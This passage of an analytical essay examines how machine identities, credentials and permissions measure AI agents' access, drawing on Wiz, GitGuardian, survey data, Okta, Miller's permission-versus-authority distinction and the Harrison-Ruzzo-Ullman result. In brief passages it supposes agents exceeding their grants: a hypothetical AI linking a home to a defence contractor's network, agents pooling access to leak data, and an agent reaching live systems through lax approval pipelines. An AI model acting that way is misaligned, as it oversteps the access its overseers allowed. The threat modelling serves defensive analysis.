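Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became briefly famous in January 2026, is an extreme case. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the agents had about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents an owner could register, so a short program running in a loop could have added millions. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and people could post as agents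 by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli concluded that the network was largely humans running fleets of bots (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Each of those 1.5 million accounts had its own API key, so an inventory of machine identities would have correctly listed them all as identities with credentials and given a ratio of 88 to 1. But a Moltbook key only let an agent post, comment, vote and send messages on Moltbook. The more valuable access was in the database's private messages, where some agents had shared keys for OpenAI's services in plain text. Wiz attributed the inflated number to how new such platforms are.

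### What leaked keys show

Surveys and registries depend on somebody deciding what an agent is. Leaked credentials can instead be sorted by the service that issued them, which the format of a key usually shows. GitGuardian, a security company, searches public code on GitHub for keys and passwords that developers left in it. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new leaks in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%.

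Leaks of AI-service keys grew more than twice as fast as total leaks, but from a small base. The growth rates imply that these keys made up 3.3% of new leaks in 2024 and 4.5% in 2025. They accounted for about 570,000 of the 7.3 million increase, or 8%. Excluding them, the total rose by 32%.

Most AI-service keys also reveal little about what AI can reach. Such a key typically lets a program call a model. GitGuardian cites 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models. Anyone holding one can send text to the model and receive text back at the owner's expense. Whether the model's output then leads to a deleted file or a payment depends on other credentials. Keys for vector stores, which are databases where applications keep documents for a model to search, are one exception because they can open a company's own data. GitGuardian found that keys for such supporting services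 leaked five times faster than keys for the main model providers.

MCP configuration files list the tools an agent can call, and often contain the keys it needs to use them, because popular setup guides tell users to put the keys there. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 worked. The true number of working secrets is probably higher, since some types can't be tested.

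Those working keys give widely varying levels of access. About a third were for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave, three services that search or read the web and give an agent little power. Another 14%, or about 300, were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. An agent with one of those can do whatever the database account is allowed to do, which might mean reading one table or erasing everything. All 24,008 equal less than 0.1% of the year's new leaks.

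Neither 4.5% nor 0.1% is a reliable estimate of the AI share of all credentials. Public GitHub has many students, hobbyists and newcomers (54% of its active developers in 2025 had made their first contribution that year), and people trying out a fashionable AI service may well be careless with its key, which would make the AI share too high. Other factors push it down. Companies keep most of their code private, and private code is about six times as likely to contain secrets. An agent that uses OAuth or a short-lived cloud identity leaves no key in the code to find. And when a developer gives an agent an ordinary database password in some other file, GitGuardian has no reason to count it as an AI credential.

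AI also adds to the number of ordinary credentials without holding them. Developers made 43% more commits (published changes to a project) in 2025 than in 2024. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Those secrets could be for services unrelated to AI, such as a payment service or a weather feed. GitGuardian stresses that people still decide what to publish, so the leaks aren't simply the tool's fault. New secrets grew more slowly than commits, so the extra code is enough to account for the whole rise. A company could truthfully say that AI drove the growth in its credentials even if it had never given an agent an account.

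### What ordinary automation adds by itself

Vendors and journalists often present growth in machine identities as growth in agents. Infosecurity Magazine ran the headline *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, but 76% is the share of organisations that reported some growth in a survey by the training organisation SANS, not the size of the increase. The survey also found that 74% of organisations already use "AI agents or automations that require credentials". This figure doesn't show how many use agents, because it also covers organisations that only have ordinary automations, such as a nightly backup script.

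Much of the growth comes from identities that software creates automatically, whether or not a company uses AI agents. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, lets a company divide its computers into sections called namespaces, and it creates a service account named "default" in each one. A company that sets up 40 namespaces automatically gets 40 service accounts. Google's cloud similarly creates a default service account when a customer turns on the virtual machine service in a project. A scan will find these accounts even though some are never used.

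Build pipelines, which compile and test software whenever a developer changes it, use up credentials even faster. GitHub's build service issues each job a new token that expires when the job ends. A team that runs 200 jobs a day goes through 73,000 tokens in a year. A running total would include all of them, though almost none would appear in a count taken at a single moment.

Pipelines keep longer-lived keys too. In late 2025 an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through shared software packages and stole secrets from the machines it reached. GitGuardian studied 6,943 of those machines and found that 59% were build machines rather than personal computers. Build machines may be overrepresented because they download packages all day, which made them likely victims. Duplication can also greatly inflate a count. The stolen data contained 294,842 copies of secrets but only 33,185 different ones,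 an average of nearly nine copies each.

Shorter certificate lifetimes are starting to inflate any machine identity count that includes every certificate issued during the year. Websites use TLS certificates to prove to browsers that they are genuine, and the maximum lifetime of a public certificate is falling in steps from 398 days to 47. A company that has 1,000 certificates and renews each one as it expires needed about 920 new ones a year under the 398-day limit. It needs about 1,800 under the 200-day limit that replaced it in 2026, and will need about 7,800 under the 47-day limit. The number valid on any given day will barely change, but a vendor's count of certificates issued during the year will rise more than eightfold between the first limit and the last, even though the company runs the same websites. Palo Alto Networks expects the change to multiply manual renewal work by eight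 to twelve.

### What share does the evidence allow?

A rough estimate of the AI agents' share needs two numbers, agents per human and machine identities per human. Gravitee's averages give 36.9 agents per business, and every business in its population has at least 250 employees, so there are at most 0.15 agents per employee. Veza's scan found 17 machine identities per human, and Entro's found 144. The table assumes that each agent has one identity of its own.

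| Basis for the number of agents | Agents per human | Share if there are 17 machine identities per human | Share if there are 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee's survey, December 2025 | At most 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Gravitee's survey, mid-2026 | At most 0.34 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Microsoft's own offices, March 2026 | About 2.2 | 13% | 1.5% |
| Palo Alto's survey, spring 2026 | 79 | Impossible | 55% |

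The last row's 79 agents per person is inconsistent with Veza's scan, which found only 17 machine identities of all kinds per person. With Entro's ratio, agents would make up 55% of machine identities, but that would still require 36 times as many agents per person as Microsoft found among its own staff.

Without that row, the estimates range from about 0.1% to 13%. Microsoft sells agents and tests them on its own employees, so an ordinary company's share should be well below Microsoft's. But managers don't know about every agent, and one agent can have several identities. If agents typically had three identities each, Gravitee's mid-2026 figure would give a share of up to 6%. The most reasonable guess for a large company in 2026 is a share in the low single digits, and anything above about 15% would need better evidence than anyone has published. The 4.5% from leaked keys is in the same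 range, but it mostly measures calls to models, so it only weakly supports this guess.

A guess like this will go out of date quickly. If agents kept growing by 30% a quarter, there would be 2.9 times as many after a year. If all machine identities also grew by the 77% a year that Palo Alto's respondents expect, the agents' share would rise by a factor of 1.6 each year, and a company at 2% today would pass 10% in three to four years.

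These percentages cover only identities created for an agent. When a company lets an agent use an existing account such as backup-svc, the inventory still lists the account as ordinary automation. The share of machine identities that agents can *use* could therefore be many times higher, and none of these surveys, scans or registries measures it.

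## Does giving an AI agent access create a new identity?

Giving an AI agent access can create one identity, several or none, depending on how the agent's owner connects it to the company's systems. Suppose a firm wants an agent to answer customers' questions about invoices, which requires reading a shared mailbox and looking up payments in the billing system. Opening an account for the agent in each system would add two machine identities. The firm could instead let the agent use an older program's account, or ask someone in the accounts department to approve the agent's access with a click. Neither option adds an identity, although the agent may end up with the same access.

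| How the agent gets access | New machine identities | New credentials or approvals | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identity of its own | 1 | At least one credential | The agent's |
| A shared service account | 0 | None, or one more key | The account's |
| An employee's OAuth grant | Usually 0 | One approval, then tokens | Usually the employee's |
| An employee's open browser or terminal | 0 | None | The employee's |
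| A server that doesn't check who is calling | 0 | None | Possibly nobody's |
| A gateway that holds credentials for many agents | 1 for all of them | Few or none per agent | Depends on the gateway |
| Separate accounts in many systems | 1 per system | At least one per system | A different account in each system |

### Routes that add identities

Agents are easiest to count when each has its own identity, and identity companies are trying to make that the norm. In August 2026, Okta released Agent SSO as part of its single sign-on service, which lets employees log in once to open all their work applications (Okta, 2026). When a compatible agent connects to a company application, Okta adds the agent to the company's directory, alongside the employees, and issues it short-lived tokens to use in place of stored keys.

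According to Okta, most agents currently reach company data through fixed API keys, one-off OAuth grants and custom integrations. A firm that already runs 200 compatible agents this way could gain up to 200 directory entries by switching to Agent SSO, without adding any agents. Okta includes the feature in its core subscription, which more than 20,000 customers use, so the change could show up in industry totals. For now the effect is limited, because agents must support the Cross App Access protocol, and Okta launched with ready-made support for 14 suppliers' products.

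Giving one agent access can also create many identities. Each business system tends to keep its own list of accounts, so an agent that works in twelve systems may need twelve accounts. If all twelve systems use one central directory, the same agent needs only one. A high count can even be a sign of caution, since a security team may split an agent's access across several accounts so that someone who steals one credential can get into only one system.

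### Routes that add none

An employee can let an agent inside an AI tool read their mail by clicking "allow" on an OAuth request. Some directories, including Microsoft's, add an identity for the tool the first time anyone in the company approves it. Approvals by a thousand more employees would add no further identities.

Grants like these are common. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports data that the security company Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Nudge found that 74% of the organisations had at least one connection to an Anthropic product and 67% had at least one to an OpenAI product. Most of the connections were OAuth grants, and both companies' products were most often connected to Google Workspace, which holds email, calendars and documents. Data sent through these connections passes directly between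 cloud services, so monitoring tools on the organisation's own network don't detect it.

Nudge also looked at agents that employees build inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools. Some of these platforms give each agent a bot account, but often the agent runs on the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who made it, or on a connection that a team shares. If a sales manager builds an agent this way in the customer database, it can reach whatever the manager can reach, and the company's central login system registers no new identity. The agent may also keep that access after the manager moves to another job.

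Among organisations that had any such agents, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Nudge observed these agents directly, and its counts are far below the 79 agents per *person* in Palo Alto Networks' survey. The comparison probably overstates the gap a little, because a tool that looks for agents on cloud platforms can miss those on employees' laptops.

AI agents on laptops often use a session that is already open. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small token, called a session cookie, which the browser attaches to every later request. If an agent takes control of the browser and clicks a button, the browser attaches the same cookie, and the website receives what looks like an ordinary request from a logged-in employee. Similarly, a coding agent that a programmer starts in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, runs under the programmer's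 own account on the computer. Unless something confines it, the agent can use whatever that account can use, which may include the programmer's login to the company's cloud platform and the key for publishing code. In both cases, nobody creates an account, issues a key or approves new access, so the counts of identities and credentials don't change.

Some systems don't even require a borrowed login. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports that when teams at large companies began building MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, each team chose its own way of checking callers. A few used full OAuth, and others used one fixed key for everybody. Some servers that monitor other software had no check because their builders regarded them as internal. Any agent that can reach such a server over the network can use its tools,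 and the server may keep no record of which agent did so.

### One identity in front of many agents

Kumar and colleagues dealt with this muddle by building a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and the tools. It is in production in front of dozens of MCP servers, and an entire workforce uses it. The gateway checks who is calling, finds the right credential for the system behind the tool, and forwards the request. It handles three kinds of request:

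- An employee asks an assistant to summarise unread mail. The employee logs in, the gateway stores the resulting token, and the assistant receives only a reference to it. The mail system sees the employee.
- An automated job compiles a team's calendar every night with no person present. It identifies itself to the gateway with a service account. The gateway then attaches a key that somebody stored there in advance.
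- An employee asks for something from a system that the company reaches only through a service account. The gateway checks that this employee may use the account and then sends the request under it. The system sees the same service account no matter who asked.

The gateway let a single registration with the company's login system cover all the MCP servers, which had each needed their own. A company with 30 servers would go from 30 such entries in its inventory to one, although the service accounts in the systems behind the servers would remain. Agents' access may well grow even as the inventory shrinks, because connecting another tool only requires registering it with the gateway.

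The gateway's own entry in the inventory is also unusual, because the keys it stores let it reach everything behind it. No single agent should get all of that access, since the gateway applies rules to each request, but an identity count doesn't include those rules. The gateway's logs can be better than what they replace. When an employee's request goes out under a service account, this gateway records both the employee and the account. A company could therefore learn much more about what its agents do while its identity count falls.

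### How common is each route?

The fullest survey on this question is the Cloud Security Alliance's online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, reported in *The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

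One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| How the organisation represents agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

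The shares, excluding "unsure", add up to 162%. If the unsure respondents chose nothing else, the other 88% chose 1.8 answers each on average, so a typical organisation connects its agents in about two ways.

Only a dedicated identity clearly adds one to the count for each agent. The largest group, application identities, is ambiguous because the application may have existed before anyone put an AI model in it. The company that gave backup-svc to an agent could correctly choose this answer without having created an identity.

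These are shares of organisations, so they don't measure what share of agents have their own identity. An organisation with one agent counts as much as one with 10,000. Suppose a survey of 100 organisations reports that 36% use dedicated identities. If those 36 organisations have 1,000 agents each, all with their own identities, and the other 64 have five agents each, all borrowing identities, then 99% of agents have their own. The survey would also report 36% if all 100 organisations had 100 agents each and the 36 had given a dedicated identity to just one agent each, but then the share of agents with their own identity would be below 1%.

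The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), lists as a finding that "most AI agents borrow identities". That may be true, but the Alliance's survey can't establish it because it didn't ask how many agents use each method.

In the survey behind that press release, 32% of respondents said they could *very clearly* distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The 68% in the headline is everyone else, and may include people who can tell the two apart most of the time, but the press release leaves out the word "very". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly. This suggests that clean separation is unusual, but not that two thirds of companies are unable to tell agents' actions from people's. It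 still matters for counting, because an analyst searching the logs for the borrowing agents would often be unable to pick them out.

Some answers also suggest that respondents weren't always describing agents they had. 18% said that their organisation uses no AI agents, yet only 15% said that agents aren't used in production, which is the basis for the press release's claim that 85% use agents in production. If 18% use none, the true figure can't be above 82%. Similarly, unless the survey put the identity question only to organisations with agents, at least 6% of respondents described how they represent agents that they don't have. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so the five-point gap between dedicated and human identities means little.

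The survey also asked how an agent's access is typically determined. Only 18% chose the agent's own permissions, while 25% chose predefined rules or automation logic, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, and 11% a shared account. Another 4% said that nobody explicitly limits the access, and 16% were unsure. At least half of the 36% that use dedicated identities for at least some agents must therefore have chosen something other than the agent's own permissions. An agent can have its own entry in the directory and still act with the permissions of whichever employee is asking. The count then correctly goes up by one, but the permissions listed under that entry don't describe what the agent can do.

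Fifty-two percent of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Another 29% said this rarely or never happens, and 19% didn't know.

According to Fortune (2026), a Gravitee survey found that 22% of organisations treat AI agents as independent identities. The difference between 22% and 36% may come only from the surveys' wording. A company that has given three agents their own accounts could tick "dedicated identity" in one survey and say in the other that it does not treat agents in general as independent.

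Direct evidence about credentials doesn't settle the question either. *Securing agentic AI* (Leung, 2025) reports an Okta analysis of GitHub files that specify how security applications connect to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Of the connections, 75% used a fixed API key, 20% a username and password, and 5% OAuth. These files cover one kind of plugin for one assistant, and they are more than a year old. They also can't show whether anyone created a new identity, because a key works the same way whether it belongs to an account opened for Copilot or to one that already existed.

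### What Okta's sign-on data show

For its Enterprise AI Index, Okta analysed a much larger dataset of anonymised sign-on records from more than 20,000 organisations between June 2022 and June 2026. It tracked 109 AI products and grouped them into 74 suites, such as Microsoft 365 or Anthropic's products.

The index measures which AI applications companies use and how quickly each one gains corporate customers. Anthropic passed OpenAI in corporate customers in March 2026 and in monthly active users a month later. It still had less than half as many corporate customers as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many active users. By June 2026, most of the companies used more than one AI platform.

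None of this shows how agents log in to other systems. A sign-on record shows that an employee opened an AI application. If the employee then starts an agent that edits code, reads a mailbox and changes a customer's address, the index doesn't cover those actions, because they take place between the agent and other systems. In the index, that employee looks the same as a colleague who used the same product to translate a menu. Okta also left out companies that reach AI models through gateways or cloud platforms, so some of the heaviest users of agents may be missing.

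Other companies have nevertheless cited the index as evidence about agents' identities. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Still Logging In as Humans*, a blog post from a company that sells software for controlling access to files, says the index shows that agents still authenticate as humans or through them, and treats this as a pattern across tens of thousands of organisations. Its evidence is a set of remarks by Fei Liu, an Okta researcher. According to Kiteworks, Liu said that organisations rely heavily on service accounts, fixed API keys and sometimes shared human logins to authorise agents, and that a company loses its audit trail when an agent inherits a person's login. Kiteworks calls service accounts the most common of the three, but gives no percentages.

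Liu's remarks don't appear in Okta's published index, and the index's sign-on data could neither confirm nor refute them. They are an expert's description of common practice, and they are probably right. Liu works for a company that sees many customers' login arrangements, and the remarks agree with Nudge's data and broadly with the Alliance's survey. But they deserve the weight of one informed opinion from someone whose company sells the remedy, and the 20,000 organisations provide no further evidence for them.

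The index contains one piece of indirect evidence. Okta dates the shift from chatbots to agents to May 2025, when companies began rapidly adopting two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. Programmers commonly run such tools on their own computers and under their own accounts. If these tools led the growth in agents, much of that growth added no machine identities.

### What counts as one agent?

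In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, argue that it is often unclear how many agents there are. This complicates the question of how many identities each agent adds. They imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant, a version of Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a service that runs on a GPT model, a group of small Qwen models tests the router, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates the work. Months later, when the Qwen models no longer exist, the FBI arrives because one of these systems connected the house to a defence contractor's network.

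Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The eighteen Claudes could be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. The GPT modules come from another company, but they worked so closely with the Claudes that they could all count as one system. The small Qwen models might be agents or tools of the others. Counting people rarely raises this problem, since each person has one body. An AI system can copy itself, split, merge with another and disappear, and even a single conversation can move between chips in different places.

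Groups of AI agents that work together on a task already exist. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. A company that used all 100 for one task could report either one agent or 101.

The number of identities depends on a separate decision by whoever set up the system, so it doesn't settle which answer is right. The inventory has one identity if all eighteen Claudes use the same key, but eighteen if a cloud platform automatically gives each running copy a workload identity, and those may all be gone twenty minutes later. The GPT service uses an account at another company, so it never appears in the homeowner's inventory. If two agents merge, both accounts stay in the directory until somebody deletes one.

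Arbel and colleagues distinguish two reasons the law would need to tell AI systems apart. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. An OAuth grant can partly provide this, since it leads back to the employee who approved it. "Thick" identity separates AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the system that misbehaved. A directory of accounts doesn't record goals, so it can't provide thick identity.

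Eighteen copies of an agent with the same key can perform the same operations as one copy with that key, though they can work faster and do more before anyone notices. Anyone who measures access directly, by the operations the key allows, doesn't need to decide whether the copies are one agent or eighteen.

The choice of unit does matter when agents hold different permissions, because two agents can combine their access by passing information to each other, as in the customer-list leak described earlier. Whether they would do so depends partly on whether they share a goal, which is how thick identity groups them. A company that worries about misaligned AI might therefore want to count together the access of all agents that run on the same model, in case they share a fault. An inventory sorted by account doesn't allow this unless it also records which model uses each account.

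As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", a new legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold property and act through a secure digital certificate, and the AI system in charge could pass limited permissions to others. They expect AI systems to sort themselves into units with common goals, because a system that controls money and computing power would share control only with systems it could rely on, and badly run corporations would go broke. This prediction about how future AI systems will respond to incentives is untested, because no such corporations exist yet. Even if the scheme worked, a register of these corporations would have the same limitation as the gateway's entry in an inventory, since any number of AI systems could act through one certificate.

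### Two firms

Two invented firms, a software company and a retailer, illustrate how this affects the count. Each has 1,000 employees and 17,000 machine identities, the 17 to 1 ratio that Veza reports.

The software company gives all 1,000 employees a coding agent that runs in their own terminals. The company creates no accounts for the agents, so its ratio stays at 17 to 1. The retailer sets up 1,000 chatbots, one for each product line, and registers every one in its directory. Each chatbot can read one folder of product manuals and can't change anything. The retailer now has 18,000 machine identities and a ratio of 18 to 1.

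At the software company, an unconfined agent can do whatever its user can do from a terminal. If 50 of the employees can change the live systems that customers depend on, the agents in their terminals can too. At the retailer, the 1,000 chatbots together can read the product manuals, which customers can probably download anyway.

The contrast between real firms would be less sharp. Many coding agents ask before they run a command, and a careful company can confine them to one project's files or cut off their network connection. Read-only access would also be dangerous if the folders held medical records instead of manuals. But an agent that may edit even one project's code can do more damage than a thousand chatbots that can only read manuals. Yet someone who saw only the counts would conclude that the retailer had given AI more access.

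Counting AI agents separately from ordinary automation would fix some of the problems with the published ratios, but it would make this comparison worse. A perfect count of identities created for AI agents would be 1,000 for the retailer and zero for the software company.

The mix of routes is changing from year to year, so differences like these may not average out, even over thousands of firms. If one agent in five always got its own identity, the number of agent identities would grow in step with the number of agents. But products like Agent SSO raise the count by moving existing agents into the directory, while gateways lower it by putting many agents behind one entry. Suppose an industry has 10,000 agents, and the share with their own identities rises from 20% to 60% in a year. The count of agent identities triples, from 2,000 to 6,000, with no new agents. If the companies also cancel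 the old shared keys, as a careful company would, those agents have less access than before.

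## Do privileges track access better than counts do?

A count gives the same weight to a chatbot that reads manuals and an account that can erase a database. The obvious fix is to look at what each identity is allowed to do. Security companies already have this information because the systems they scan list permissions as well as accounts. Veza (2025) reports that 0.01% of machine identities control 80% of cloud permissions.

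Take a company with a million machine identities. At Veza's proportions, 100 of them hold 80% of the permissions, or 0.8% each. The other 999,900 share the remaining 20%, about 0.00002% each. One of the powerful hundred therefore holds as much as 40,000 ordinary identities. (Because 0.01% is a rounded figure, the true factor could be anywhere from about 27,000 to 80,000.)

If this company deleted 90% of its ordinary identities, its count would fall by 90% but its permissions by only 18%. Deleting the hundred powerful identities would remove 80% of the permissions and barely change the count. Letting an AI agent use one of those hundred would give it as many permissions as 40,000 new ordinary accounts would, without adding to the count.

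These calculations assume that the 0.01% hold 80% of cloud permissions, but Help Net Security, describing the same Veza report, says they control 80% of cloud resources. Several identities can control one resource, so on that reading the other 999,900 might reach most of the same databases and servers, and the 18% figure would no longer follow. On either reading, a tiny group of identities can reach most of what the company keeps in the cloud.

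Veza's best-known average, 96,000 permissions, almost certainly describes people, so it is no guide to a typical service account. Veza's announcement gives it as the average per identity, but Help Net Security gives it as the average per *worker* and reports a total of more than 230 billion permissions. Dividing the total by the average gives about 2.4 million holders, which is close to the 2.6 million users implied by Veza's figures on former employees and far below its roughly 22 million machine identities.

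### Do 9% of machine identities have too much access, or 97%?

Entro's figures for excessive privileges vary widely with the definition used. For the first half of 2025, Cabra reports that 5.5% of machine identities in Amazon's cloud have administrator privileges and that nearly 9% have more access than they use. A year earlier, Entro's figure for machine identities with excessive privileges was 97%, according to Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities*. Other companies' results vary just as widely. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported 99% in 2022.

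| Source | Finding | Test applied | Identities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2022 | 99% have excessive permissions | Permissions unused for 60 days or more | Users, roles, services and resources in the cloud |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 50% are "super admins" | Access to all permissions and all resources | People and software on three cloud platforms |
| Entro, 2024, in Help Net Security | 97% have excessive privileges | No stated threshold | Machine identities of many kinds |
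| Entro, 2025, in Cabra | Nearly 9% are overprivileged | More access than the identity uses | Machine identities in Amazon's cloud |
| Entro, 2025, in Cabra | 5.5% are administrators | Administrator privileges | Machine identities in Amazon's cloud |

The two figures must measure different things, because a fall from 97% to 9% in about a year would be a remarkably large clean-up, and Cabra describes security gaps that are still widening. The measures could differ in several ways.

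The threshold alone could account for most of the gap. A company might have ten accounts with 20 permissions each, where nine accounts use 19 permissions and the tenth uses two. It could truthfully report that 100% of its accounts are overprivileged if one unused permission is enough to count, or 10% if an account has to leave more than half its permissions unused.

The result also depends on whether the test compares an account's privileges with what the account *uses* or with what each program *needs*. Entro's 2024 research found that 60% of machine identities are used by more than one application. Suppose one program reads orders, another issues refunds, and both log in with the same account. The account uses all its privileges, so a test based on use shows no excess. But each program can do something it doesn't need to do, so a test based on need would flag the account.

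Microsoft found in 2023 that over 80% of machine identities on cloud platforms were idle, meaning they had used none of their permissions in the last 90 days. These idle identities all had more access than they used. Entro's 9% figure must therefore leave out idle accounts or put them in another category, unless its customers have remarkably few of them.

The two years' figures also cover different populations. The 2025 figures cover only Amazon's cloud, where an administrator can limit an account to one action on one resource. The 2024 figure included keys and tokens from many services, and many smaller services issue only one type of key, which gives full access. Entro Labs also combined its customers' data with surveys and other companies' reports in 2024, so it isn't clear that 97% is a scan result.

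The 9% of machine identities that fail the test probably includes only extreme cases. An administrator in Amazon's cloud has thousands of rights and can hardly use them all, so nearly all of the 5.5% that are administrators should fail. That leaves about 3.5% that fail without being administrators, which is very low given Microsoft's finding that machine identities use less than 5% of their permissions.

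Even administrators differ widely in how much they can access. If 5.5% of a million identities could do everything, there would be 55,000 of them with equal shares, and no group of 100 could hold more than 0.2% of the permissions. Veza's 100 identities hold 80%. This is probably because an administrator in Amazon's cloud usually has full rights within one customer account, and large companies split their systems across many such accounts, which can contain anything from the payment system to a forgotten test server.

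Microsoft's "over 50%" is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. It reported ten machine identities per human, so people make up 9% of all identities. If half of all identities are super admins, then at least 82% of the super admins must be software. Microsoft puts that share at "over 40%", which would be a true but odd way to describe 82%. It may have averaged percentages from separate customers, in which case the figures need not be consistent with each other.

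### Adding up permissions

Permissions aren't equal units, which is a problem for an analyst who wants to avoid these labels by totalling the permissions that AI agents hold. A reporting script with separate permissions to read 300 files would add 300 times as much to the total as a clean-up job whose one permission lets it delete the customer database.

Sorting permissions by risk does little to distinguish a reporting script from a clean-up job, because the high-risk category is so broad. Microsoft counted over 40,000 permissions on the main cloud platforms and rated more than half of them high-risk, meaning that they could leak data or disrupt or degrade a service.

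Wildcards are a worse problem for counting permissions. Cloud platforms let an administrator write a rule with an asterisk in place of a name, so a single line can permit every action on every resource. Someone who counts lines will record one permission for the most powerful account in the company. Software can expand the asterisk into all the operations it covers, but the total then depends on how many operations and resources exist. An account that may read everything in a store of 10,000 files has 10,000 permissions, and it will have 20,000 if the store grows to 20,000 files, although nobody has granted it anything new. The total also rises when a cloud provider launches a new service, because a broad enough wildcard covers the new operations from the first day.

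A total also counts unused rights the same as used ones. That is reasonable for AI agents, since an agent, unlike a fixed script, may start using such a right at any time. For ordinary automation, unused rights are mostly a sign of untidy permission management, and a total that covers both kinds of system mixes this untidiness with the access given to AI.

Some tools instead measure the gap between the permissions an identity has and those it uses. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index did this, and also took account of the identity's access to high-risk resources. Measuring this gap is a sensible way to find permissions that a company can remove without breaking anything. But the gap could be a badly misleading measure of access, because an agent that rewrites the customer database every night has no unused permission there. A company could also shrink the gap by giving its agents more work,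 without reducing their access.

### An agent that may only propose

The deeper problem is that a permission list, even a perfect one, covers only what an identity can do directly.

A software company might give an AI agent only one permission on its code, to propose changes. The agent can't add a change to the main version of the code, and it has no account on the live systems. When an engineer approves a proposal, a deployment pipeline installs the change on the live servers. The pipeline is an ordinary program with its own powerful identity.

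If the agent proposes a line that erases old customer records and the engineer approves it, the pipeline installs the line and the servers erase the records. The agent never had permission to erase anything. Its effective access depends on how carefully the engineer reviews its proposals. That access stays small if the engineer reads every line, but probably not if the engineer approves forty proposals in a morning. If the company then replaces the engineer with a rule that approves any change that passes the automatic tests, the agent can in effect rewrite the live system, even though its permission list still has the same single entry.

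Many teams run tests as soon as a proposal arrives, which means executing the proposed code on a build machine. If that machine holds keys to other systems, the agent's code may be able to use them before a person has reviewed it.

Mark Miller described this situation in *Robust Composition* (2006), which separates *permission*, what a program may do directly, from *authority*, the effects it can cause directly or through other programs. In Miller's example, Bob may not write to a system's password file, but Alice may, and she writes there whatever Bob asks. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file without the permission. Authority in this sense is very close to effective access. Miller defined both terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions based on a small programming language.

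Miller also set out what an analyst can hope to calculate. Applied to the code-proposing agent, the main quantities look like this, and each row includes everything in the row above it:

| Quantity | For the agent | Can anyone calculate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Propose changes | Trivially, but they leave out indirect access |
| Actual authority | Whatever the reviewer will in fact let through | Not in practice, because it depends on how every program involved will behave |
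| Authority, given the known behaviour of some programs | Everything the pipeline can change except payment code, if the pipeline always blocks changes to that | Often, and safely if the knowledge is right |
| Authority, if every program passes on whatever it receives | Everything the pipeline can change | Easily, but it is often far too high |

The last two rows are useful because they err towards overstating access. If the highest estimate doesn't include the payroll system, the agent can't reach payroll through any link that the analyst has recorded. Miller's most cautious estimate assumes that every program may try anything, and an analyst who worries about misaligned AI should assume the same of the agent.

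The tighter estimate depends on programs behaving predictably. Someone can read a twenty-line script that blocks changes to payment code and see what it will do. If the reviewer is another AI model, there is no such script to read, so a cautious analyst has to assume that the model might approve anything. The estimate then rises back to the figure in the bottom row.

### What theory rules out

Even the narrower question of who could gain a *permission* has no general solution. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's access rules as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing. A fixed set of commands changes the table. One command might let a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it, and another might let a program create a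 file.

They wanted a user to be able to tell, before giving away a right, whether it could later spread to somebody who shouldn't have it. In the table, that would mean some sequence of commands could put the right into a cell that didn't have it. They proved that no algorithm can tell correctly whether this is possible for every set of commands and every starting table.

The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represented each square of the tape by a row of the table, and each symbol by a right. They wrote commands that change the table exactly as the machine changes its tape. One right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether that will happen, so none can determine for every table whether the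 right will spread.

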